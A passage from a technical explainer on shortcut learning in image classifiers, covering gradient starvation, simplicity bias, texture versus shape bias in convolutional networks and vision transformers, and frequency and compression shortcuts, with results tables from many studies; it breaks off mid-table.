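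The proof covers two-layer fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width, on data in which each class lies close to its centre. It also uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel. The first eight derivatives are the same for both features, so the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size, for which the experiments are better evidence.

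The assumption that classes lie close to their centres matters more than it might seem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, point out that real images are widely scattered, and they analyse linear networks on clusters of examples without this assumption. In the simplest case, the trained network gives the direction of a cluster the weight

πm / (v + πm²)

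where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the examples, in which the proxy is right, and another with 5%, in which it is wrong, and let m be 1 for both. If v is 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. If v is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05. Even a fully trained linear network can thus depend mostly on the larger cluster, because of the number of examples in it and not because of its amplitude. The result holds for the squared-error loss, so the drive towards a large margin cannot be the only cause.

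Lim and colleagues also measured availability in a ResNet-18 by checking how well different sets of labels aligned with the network's kernel. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, shortcut labels aligned better than the correct labels. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made before training would be.

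### How a fitted proxy starves other features

In the worked example, every example pushed the weights with a factor of ½ because the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.5. In general, the factor is 1 minus that probability, so it shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

| Score in favour of the correct label | Probability of the correct label | Push on the weights, compared with the start |
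|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.3% |

Suppose a detector already gives a cow picture a score of 5 because of the grass. The picture now has only about 1% of its original influence on the weights, so the network learns little from it about the cow's horns and legs. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* after finding that frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

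*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general theory. Its simplest demonstration uses points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. If no straight line can separate the crescents, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, changes to the architecture and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

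They formally define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. They prove that this happens in very wide networks trained with the cross-entropy loss, when there are two classes and two features of unequal strength that influence each other's learning. Hermann and colleagues note that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity with availability, so the theorem does not show which of the two causes the starvation.

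One experiment with coloured handwritten digits does not show whether a network favours a feature because it is easier to extract or because it predicts the label better. A network was trained to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The network scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit agreed with the label only 75% of the time. In training, colour was therefore the more predictive feature as well as probably the easier one to extract, and even an optimal classifier would have relied on it.

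A further result from this experiment is better evidence for the mechanism. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large scores, which stops the network from becoming very confident and so keeps the gradients from vanishing. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colours, since it scored 9.4% on images that had colour but no digit, exactly as the ordinary network did. What changed was that it had also learned the shapes well enough to overrule the colours. (The researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test images, so the size of the gain is probably optimistic.)

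They compare the problem to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A reader who follows the arrows makes no mistakes and has no reason to learn chess. They think the harm comes from not learning chess, rather than from learning the arrows. Starvation can also be useful, because a network that ignores the weaker features is less likely to overfit if the strongest one remains reliable in new images.

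### Simple features against complex ones

A feature's availability depends on how complicated it is to compute, as well as on its amplitude and area. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. A feature is simple if one threshold separates the classes, with negatives below it and positives above. In their complex features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the network needs four or six thresholds.

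Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each perfectly predictive of the label. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex features at once, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the data.

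Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit and gave the same answers whatever the photograph showed. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. This total reliance on the digit may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds networks that do use the photograph in the same task, by treating the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features.

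Another of their experiments showed that a shortcut can lower accuracy on ordinary test data as well as on unusual images. The simple feature now predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each of the complex features still did so 100% of the time. Small fully connected networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out examples, although they could have scored 100%. Searching over learning rates and other settings did not help. The data were synthetic, and the choice between features may rarely be so clean for real categories.

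In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) asked whether one can predict which feature training will favour. They made pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. To measure how easily a network could access a feature, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier to read the feature from one of its upper layers. They also did this for untrained networks with random weights, where colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

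Researchers trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks mainly kept colour over shape, and shape over texture, which matches how easily each feature could be read from them before training. Training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to read, so it had partly suppressed information that was useful for the task. The order may depend on how the researchers drew the pictures, so networks may not favour shape over texture in photographs.

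In a separate experiment without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network two features. The hard one, which required combining inputs nonlinearly, was right 90% of the time. The easy one required only a weighted sum, and they varied how often it was right. The network already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one when the easy feature was right only 80% of the time.

### What recent theory changes

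Most proofs so far replace the network with a simpler approximation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead analyses a two-layer ReLU network under ordinary training. In its data, the correct label depends on whether two input bits differ. Neither bit alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. A third bit is the proxy, which matches the label except in a share λ of the examples, and the remaining bits are noise.

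A theoretical analysis proves that the network learns the proxy first and exponentially fast. Its response to the correct rule also grows exponentially at the beginning, but from a starting value about √d times smaller, where d is the number of input bits. Once the network classifies most examples confidently through the proxy, the remaining gradient is so small that its response to the correct rule stops growing. If examples that don't fit the proxy are rare enough, accuracy approaches 0% on them and 100% on the rest. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the correct rule if the proxy were absent.

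The proof applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks as the number of input bits grows. With a fixed share, the outcome can differ. In simulations with 100 bits, the proxy still dominated at 10% exceptions, but with a larger share the network eventually learned the correct rule too. It retained the proxy in some neurons, while others carried the correct rule.

Exceptions matter because gradient starvation does not affect them. A network that follows the proxy gets them wrong, so they keep pushing on the weights at nearly full strength while the other examples fall silent. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that this can make a strong proxy helpful. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The proxy was whether the largest of the five was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the network at some point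 got every one of 2,048 exceptions right:

| Share of training examples that fit the proxy | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

When the proxy held for 90% of examples, the exceptions produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the other examples by the end of training. This seems to have driven a reorganisation in the larger network that replaced the proxy with the correct rule, while the smaller network kept relying on the proxy. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for this mechanism as correlational, and the percentages cannot be assumed to apply to convolutional networks trained on photographs. Still, the larger network often learned the correct rule with 10% exceptions, the same share that left the proxy dominant in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation, so the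 share of exceptions alone does not determine the outcome.

Which feature training favours also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label to correct the rule's errors. Suppose a background rule has L = 100 and D = 0.30, while a shape rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.05. The background rule gives the shorter total until N reaches 3,600, after which the shape rule does. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits switched features in the order this account predicts.

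More data can also move a network from the intended rule to a more complex shortcut. In some of the images, a small watermark helped to predict the label, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. The theory predicts that a network will not use such a cue when data are scarce, but will use it once there are enough examples for the improved prediction to outweigh the added complexity. There may therefore be a range of dataset sizes within which the network learns the intended rule. However, if the proxy and the category always occur together in the training images, both rules have the same D, and the simpler rule is shorter for every N.

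The preference also depends on the *optimiser*, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a two-layer network learned to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos in images with a small corner patch, coloured differently for each class. When the researchers swapped the colours in the test, accuracy was 66.6% for a network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 86% for one trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates also reduce reliance on proxies, probably because misclassified exceptions then cause updates big enough to undo that reliance.

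The best choice of optimiser depends on which feature is more prominent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at more even rates, on digits with an added pixel that serves as the proxy. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it tends to learn the more prominent feature, which was the digit. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD tended to learn the pixel instead, and Muon did better.

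## Why are repeated textures and colours so easy for a convolutional network?

A feature's availability, or how prominent it is to a network, depends on the network as well as on the picture. Repeated textures and large areas of colour are highly available to a convolutional network because each filter applies the same weights to every small patch of the picture, and a pooling step then adds up its responses. A texture or colour that fills many patches therefore produces a large total.

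### From a small patch to a total

Colour is the easiest feature to compute. A filter needs only one pixel to respond to tawny fur, with positive weights on the red and green channels and a negative weight on blue. Responding to a texture takes a patch about as large as one repeat of the pattern, such as one spot and the fur around it. Global shape takes a much larger area, because the network must compare points that lie far apart. Without pooling, n layers of 3-by-3 filters cover an area 2n + 1 pixels across, so it would take 50 layers to span 101 pixels. Pooling widens this area faster, and the last layers of a deep network can draw on most of the image. But a network can detect spots within its first few layers, while using global shape requires it to carry the positions of the parts through many layers and combine them near the end.

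Because the weights are the same everywhere, a repeated pattern can also trigger the same filter at many positions. In a padded image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 3-by-3 filter has 50,176 positions. If a leopard's coat covers 30% of the picture, the filter passes over the coat about 15,000 times, but over a nose 10 pixels across only about 100 times. During training, the gradient for a shared weight is the sum of the gradients from all positions, so one photograph of a leopard provides thousands of very similar examples of spotted fur and few of the nose.

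Pooling then turns these responses into a total. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to maps of 7 by 7 cells and averages each map. Suppose one map responds to a spotted coat with an evidence of 1 in 40 of the 49 cells, and another responds to a distinctive part, the face, with an evidence of 5 in two cells:

| Feature | Cells | Evidence per cell | Average over 49 cells | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
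| Spotted coat | 40 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Face | 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |

The face provides five times as much evidence per cell as the coat, but after averaging it contributes only a quarter as much. It would need to provide evidence of 20 per cell to match the coat. If the network took the maximum of each map instead, the face would outweigh the coat by 5 to 1.

Averaging also makes weak evidence more reliable if it is widespread. Suppose every cell has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. In a single cell, the coat is then easy to miss, at one standard deviation above zero, while the face stands out at five. The average of 49 cells has an error of only 1/7, so the coat now lies 5.7 standard deviations above zero and the face 1.4. (Neighbouring cells of a real map see overlapping parts of the image and make similar errors, which would lower both figures but leave the ratio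 between them at four.)

This doesn't force the network to use the spots, because the classification head could give the face four times the weight. But if both features predict the label equally well, the first gradient step gives the coat more weight instead, which squares its fourfold lead in amplitude into a 16-fold lead in the score.

### Pooling in a box detector

A box detector that pools a region averages over the cells inside the box, so the result depends on where the texture lies. Suppose the 40 cells show grass around a cow, and the cow's box covers nine cells, of which two show grass and two show the distinctive head. The grass now averages 0.22 and the head 1.11. If the 40 cells instead show the animal's coat, a tight box of 42 cells contains all of them along with the two head cells, and the coat still averages more than the head, at 0.95 compared with 0.24. Region pooling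 can therefore weaken a background texture but does little against a texture on the object itself.

Even the advantage over backgrounds is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because a cell inside the box can carry information about the grass outside it. Some designs also pool differently. The original Faster R-CNN divides each region into a small grid, keeps the largest value in each part of the grid, and gives each part its own weights.

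One-stage detectors score each cell separately, with no final average over the map, so 40 coat cells don't outweigh one cell with face evidence of 5. However, each cell late in the network has a wide *receptive field*, the area of the image that can affect it. Earlier layers have already combined many positions within that area, so repeated patterns can still add up. The grass around a cow can therefore raise the score of a cell at the cow's centre, even though most cells that show only grass are negative examples.

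### Networks that can only add up patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of networks called BagNets to test how well a network can classify images by adding up evidence from small patches alone. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field, so each cell of the last map depended on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. A linear classifier turned the features of each patch into evidence for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the network averaged this evidence over all patches, with no information about how they were arranged.

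With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 80.5% of images. This *top-5 accuracy* is about the same as that of AlexNet, the convolutional network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, a BagNet scored 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 93%, and earlier methods that counted local features had reached at most 75%.

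The strength of the evidence in each patch mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced it with 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and for some thresholds the top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original. Counting the patches that favoured each category therefore worked nearly as well.

Some of the most influential patches were clearly proxies for the category. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. But local features are not always textures or background. Much of the evidence came from eyes, legs, beaks and the edges of objects, and the forest behind a deer had little influence on the BagNets' predictions.

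BagNets can predict most ImageNet labels without using the arrangement of an object's parts, but an ordinary network might still use it. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran several tests on ordinary networks. In one, they scrambled images with a program that preserves the statistics of local features but destroys the global shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder. The program does not work with the features of newer designs such as ResNet, so this result may not extend to them.

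In another test, researchers masked the 100 small patches that a BagNet found most important, about 13% of the image. The average probability that VGG-16 assigned to its first choice fell to 0.19, but the figure fell only to 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for the deeper ResNet-152. Parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart also contributed almost independently to VGG-16's score, while in deeper networks their contributions depended more on each other. VGG-16 thus behaved much like a BagNet, and the deeper networks less so.

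An older result also suggests that the arrangement of features matters little for classifying ImageNet images. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Gatys and colleagues summarised a network's feature maps by recording which features occur together, but not where. A linear classifier using only this summary was almost as accurate as the original network.

### How cropping and colour changes shift the preference

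*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that shapes are not hard for convolutional networks to learn, so architecture alone does not explain their preference for textures. The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which shape and texture varied independently, using either the shape or the texture as the label. The clearest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, since the two tasks then differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

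They traced part of the preference for texture to random cropping, a routine step in training. Programs usually cut a random piece out of each training image, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and enlarge it to the standard size. In the leopard example, a crop of a fifth of the picture will usually be mostly coat, but most such crops will miss the face. The label is "leopard" whether or not the face is included. Random cropping therefore makes the face less predictive as well as less available.

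To measure the effect, Hermann and colleagues used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. A network's *shape bias* is the share of its answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Training on a fixed crop from the centre raised it in all four networks they tried:

| Network | Shape bias with random crops | Shape bias with centre crops |
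|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

All four still preferred texture. Centre crops lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.6% to 70.7%, because random crops also protect against overfitting.

Changing the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours of half the images, then added blur, noise and other changes one after another. These are the results for ResNet-50:

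| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
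| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Colour distortion and blur did not reduce accuracy, but larger crops and heavier changes did. The final network's answers matched the shape more often than the texture, but 38% matched neither. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, which have little texture, rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. The architecture was ResNet-50 throughout, so its design alone cannot explain a bias towards texture.

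Pooling may still discard some of the shape information in the network's features. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape and texture of cue-conflict images from the features inside ResNet-50. Just before the final averaging, the classifiers identified the texture 80.9% of the time and the shape 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. After the averaging, they identified the shape less accurately. That fits the worked example, though the drop could also occur because averaging leaves a classifier with far fewer numbers.

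### Frequency shortcuts

Repeated patterns have a simple mathematical description. Fourier analysis represents an image as a sum of waves that span the whole picture, each with its own direction, strength and *spatial frequency*, the number of cycles that fit into the image. Broad changes in brightness have low frequencies and fine details have high ones. A fence with a slat every 8 pixels repeats 28 times across a 224-pixel image, so its energy is concentrated at 28 cycles and multiples of 28. A single nose does not repeat in this way, so its energy is spread over many frequencies. A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a category.

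Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) began *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* with artificial images whose frequencies they could control. One category contained only one band of frequencies. ResNet-18 learned this category first whether the band was low or high, so it favoured whatever distinguished the categories most clearly rather than low frequencies as such.

They then trained networks on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. For each category, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and recorded how much the loss increased. They kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most, filtered out the rest from all test images, and ran the network again. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18:

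| Category whose frequencies remain | Recall, full images | Recall, filtered images | Filtered images of other categories given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues inferred a frequency shortcut for categories with both high recall and a high rate of false labels, such as zebras and container ships. This shows that a few frequencies are sufficient, but not that the network depends on them when given the whole picture. In their more direct example, the network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.8% confidence. It labelled a horse "ox" with 93.7% confidence and gave "zebra" only 2.1% (the ten categories did not include horses). When they blended the two pictures, using 40% of the clothes and 60% of the horse, the confidence in "zebra"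 was 97.3%.

Augmentation sometimes replaced one shortcut with another. When the researchers added training images with altered textures to encourage the use of shape, recall on filtered images fell to 6% for zebras but rose to 98% for Siamese cats. The network also labelled 55% of the other filtered images "Siamese cat". The frequencies that remained for this category seemed to carry shape rather than texture.

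Testing frequencies one by one is slow, and it misses sets that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a search fast enough to examine all 1,000 ImageNet categories. It divides the frequencies into large blocks, tries many random selections of 60% of them, and keeps the selections with the lowest loss for each category. It then repeats this with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶) remain. For ResNet-18 the search took about 220 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the old method.

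They counted a category as having a shortcut if recall on its filtered images exceeded a threshold. The number of such categories depends heavily on the threshold:

| Network | Recall above 10% | Above 30% | Above 50% | Above 70% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
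| CCT, a transformer with convolutional layers | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

Strong frequency shortcuts appear to be rare on ImageNet, although the faster search can miss some. The definition also no longer requires a high rate of false labels, so it may include features that identify the category correctly. For example, the only category above 90% for ResNet-18 is "window screen", and a fine, regular mesh is arguably the defining feature of one.

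The effect of frequency shortcuts on new images depended on whether the images preserved texture. On images with added noise, blur or similar damage, the networks did better on categories with frequency shortcuts than on the others. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions, they did worse on the categories with shortcuts. CCT and ResNet-50 were about equally accurate on ordinary images. CCT had the most shortcuts of the four networks, yet it scored 57.7% on damaged images, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50. A frequency shortcut may therefore do little harm if the network has also learned other features.

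### Traces that people cannot see

Some patterns that cover a whole image are too faint for people to notice. JPEG compression simplifies a picture block by block, leaving slight traces almost everywhere, and cameras leave traces of their own. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use these traces. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one to each ImageNet category, and recompressed the training images. In some versions of the dataset, nearly every image was compressed with its category's settings, while in others the settings were random.

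As the compression settings became more predictive of the category, ResNet-50 did worse on the original test images but better on test images with the same pairing of settings and categories. Its features also carried more information about other traces, such as resizing and camera make, so it seems to have become sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. When the settings were random, its features carried less information about compression than those of a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet itself contains a weak link between compression and category, though random recompression could also have trained the network to ignore such traces.

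Some of the augmentations that weaken the preference for texture also made ResNet-50 less sensitive to traces of image processing and of the camera used. Blur alone reduced its sensitivity to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced both.

### Are vision transformers less susceptible?

A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and uses *attention*, which lets each patch draw on information from all the others, even in the first layer. It should therefore be able to compare distant parts of the image more easily than a convolutional network can. Whether this makes it less prone to shortcuts depends on the proxy.

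Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to each training image in four datasets of small images, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The square was in a different position for each category, so its position could stand in for the category. All three types of network they tested were nearly perfect on test images with the square and much worse on images without it. The gap in accuracy was largest for vision transformers, smaller for fully connected networks, and smallest for convolutional networks.

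This experiment says little about textures. The square looked the same in every category, so only its position was informative, and shared weights and pooling make position hard for a convolutional network to use. Transformers, by contrast, usually receive *positional encodings*, numbers that identify the location of each patch. In a follow-up, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, report that transformers without these encodings did nearly as well as convolutional networks. (The abstract of the same paper contradicts this, describing such transformers as especially dependent on shortcuts.)

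Both papers also found that a high learning rate increased reliance on the square, but other work has found that large learning rates reduce reliance on proxies. The results may differ because the square's position matched the label in every training image, so there were no exceptions for large updates to correct.

When the planted proxy is a texture, convolutional networks lose their advantage. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained small networks to recognise four shapes filled with four textures that usually matched the shape. They then tested the networks on shapes with the wrong texture:

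| Network | Accuracy with matching textures | Accuracy with conflicting textures | Answers following the conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 89.4% | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Small vision transformer | 100% | 3.8% | 93.7% |

On textured handwritten digits, a small attention-based network did better than a convolutional one. After training on images where the texture always matched the digit, the attention-based network correctly classified 48.0% of images where the two conflicted, compared with 3.2% for the convolutional network.

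Park and colleagues also took features from larger pretrained networks of both kinds and trained only a final classifier, using CIFAR-10 pictures with an added texture. When the texture in the training pictures matched the category no more often than chance, the classifiers averaged 56.9% accuracy on images whose texture and category conflicted. When it always matched, they averaged 11.4% accuracy on those images and followed the texture on 85.5%. These averages do not show which kind of network did better.

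In a closer comparison on ImageNet, Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with attention. The shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. However, their attention layers covered only a small neighbourhood, and the rest of the design was unchanged. The result suggests that convolution itself is not the main cause of the preference for texture, but small receptive fields in the early layers and pooling at the end could still contribute.

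## Are convolutional networks biased towards texture?

The shape-bias scores in the last section come from a test that Robert Geirhos and his colleagues in Tübingen introduced in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They concluded that convolutional networks trained on photographs recognise objects mainly by local texture, while people recognise them by shape. This became the standard view. Since 2022, several groups have objected that the test images exaggerate the difference, and that some apparent reliance on texture is reliance on small pieces of shape.

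### The cat with elephant skin

The Tübingen team began with silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. Networks recognised them much less well than people did, but this could have been because the networks had never seen such pictures in training. The team therefore made images that look more like photographs but contain evidence for two categories.

They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur. For manufactured objects, it was often many of them together, such as bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. The team then combined the pictures by *style transfer*, which adjusts an image until its features in a network match the layout of one picture and the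 texture statistics of another. This produced 1,280 images, of which 1,200 combined two different categories.

The best-known example is an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat image "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labelled the version with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

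Ten people classified the same images. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and the participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The whole study had nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials. The shape bias described earlier is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture.

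| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People told to ignore shape and report texture still showed a substantial shape bias. A deeper ResNet trained on Open Images was about as biased towards texture as one trained on ImageNet, so the bias is not specific to one dataset.

### Training on painted photographs

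To find out whether the training images cause the preference, the team built *Stylized-ImageNet* by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The style is unrelated to the category, so texture no longer predicts the label, but the outlines of objects mostly survive.

A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. Its top-5 accuracy on stylised images was 79.0%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, so the task is harder but still learnable. Small patches are no longer enough, as a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 70.0% on ImageNet but 10.0% on the stylised version. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images also scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while the ordinary network scored only 16.4% on stylised ones.

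The team then used the retrained networks as the body of a Faster R-CNN box detector and tested it on PASCAL VOC:

| Training images for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | mAP of the box detector |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" attributes the 4.4-point gain in object detection to shape, since a hand-drawn box follows an object's outline. But the network trained only on stylised images, which had the 81% shape bias, brought no gain. The networks that helped had trained on both the original and the stylised images, twice as many in total, and this variety may matter more than the preference for shape.

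### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies the elephant-skin texture to the whole picture. If the cat fills 30% of the picture, 70% of the texture lies outside the cat, where it doesn't conflict with the cat's shape. A network that averages its feature maps over the image includes all of the texture in that average.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, removed this advantage by fading the background to white in steps. They also changed the test to one that psychologists use with children. Each trial had three images: a reference, one with the same shape in a different texture, and one with the same texture on a different shape. They passed all three through a network and recorded whether the shape match or the texture match had features closer to those of the reference.

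A standard ResNet-50 chose the shape in only about 2% of trials with the textured background, but chose it slightly more often than the texture when the background was white. Vision transformers chose the shape in 70–80% of trials. A ResNet-50 with the same architecture as the standard network, but trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, came close to 100%.

These figures need care because an untrained ResNet-50 also chose the shape fairly often. Images that shared a shape had the same outline in the same place, so overlapping pixels alone could have made them similar. When the researchers moved the shapes to random positions, every model still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, the preference for shape was weaker, and some models favoured texture when the shapes were large.

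Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, repeated the masking on 86 models, this time with a version of the usual score, and shape bias rose consistently. Removing the background from the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did, even though masking does not change the network.

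### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the conflict test shows which cue a network prefers when two disagree, but not how much it depends on either. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points if its texture is present and 2 points if its shape is. The cat with elephant skin then gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network follows the texture every time and has a shape bias of zero. But if we smooth away an ordinary cat's fur, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none, so the network is still right without the texture it prefers.

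They also criticise how the images were made. The texture half of an image often includes colours and recognisable bits of objects, such as parts of chairs or clock faces, so a "texture" answer may be a response to local shape. The icons that people clicked on in Tübingen showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

Their alternative is *feature suppression*, which weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

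- To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

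| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
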